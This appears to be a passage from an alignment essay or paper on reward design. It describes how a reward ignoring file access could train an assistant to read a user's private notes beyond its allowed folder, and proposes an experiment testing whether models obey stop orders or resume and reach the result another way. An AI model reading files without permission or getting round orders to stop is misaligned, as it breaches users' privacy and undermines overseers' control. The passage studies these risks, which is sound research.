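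Limits on what the assistant may do raise a similar problem. Suppose the programmer lets the assistant read only the project folder, but notes elsewhere on her computer would show whether she wants the old data. Each question reduces the reward by 1. If the reward depends on questions and the final result but not on which files the assistant read, the assistant earns 1 more by reading the notes than by asking her. Training would then favor reading files without permission over asking.

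Researchers could test this directly by training two copies of one model on the same requests, rewarding only one of them for useful questions, and then telling both to stop during tasks on which they had asked nothing. Some requests should state the goal clearly enough that the model is confident about it, because an unsure model already has a reason to stop. The researchers would record whether each copy stopped, resumed later or reached the same result another way. Some of the orders to stop should be mistaken, because a model that stops only when it agrees would pass a test in which every order was sensible.
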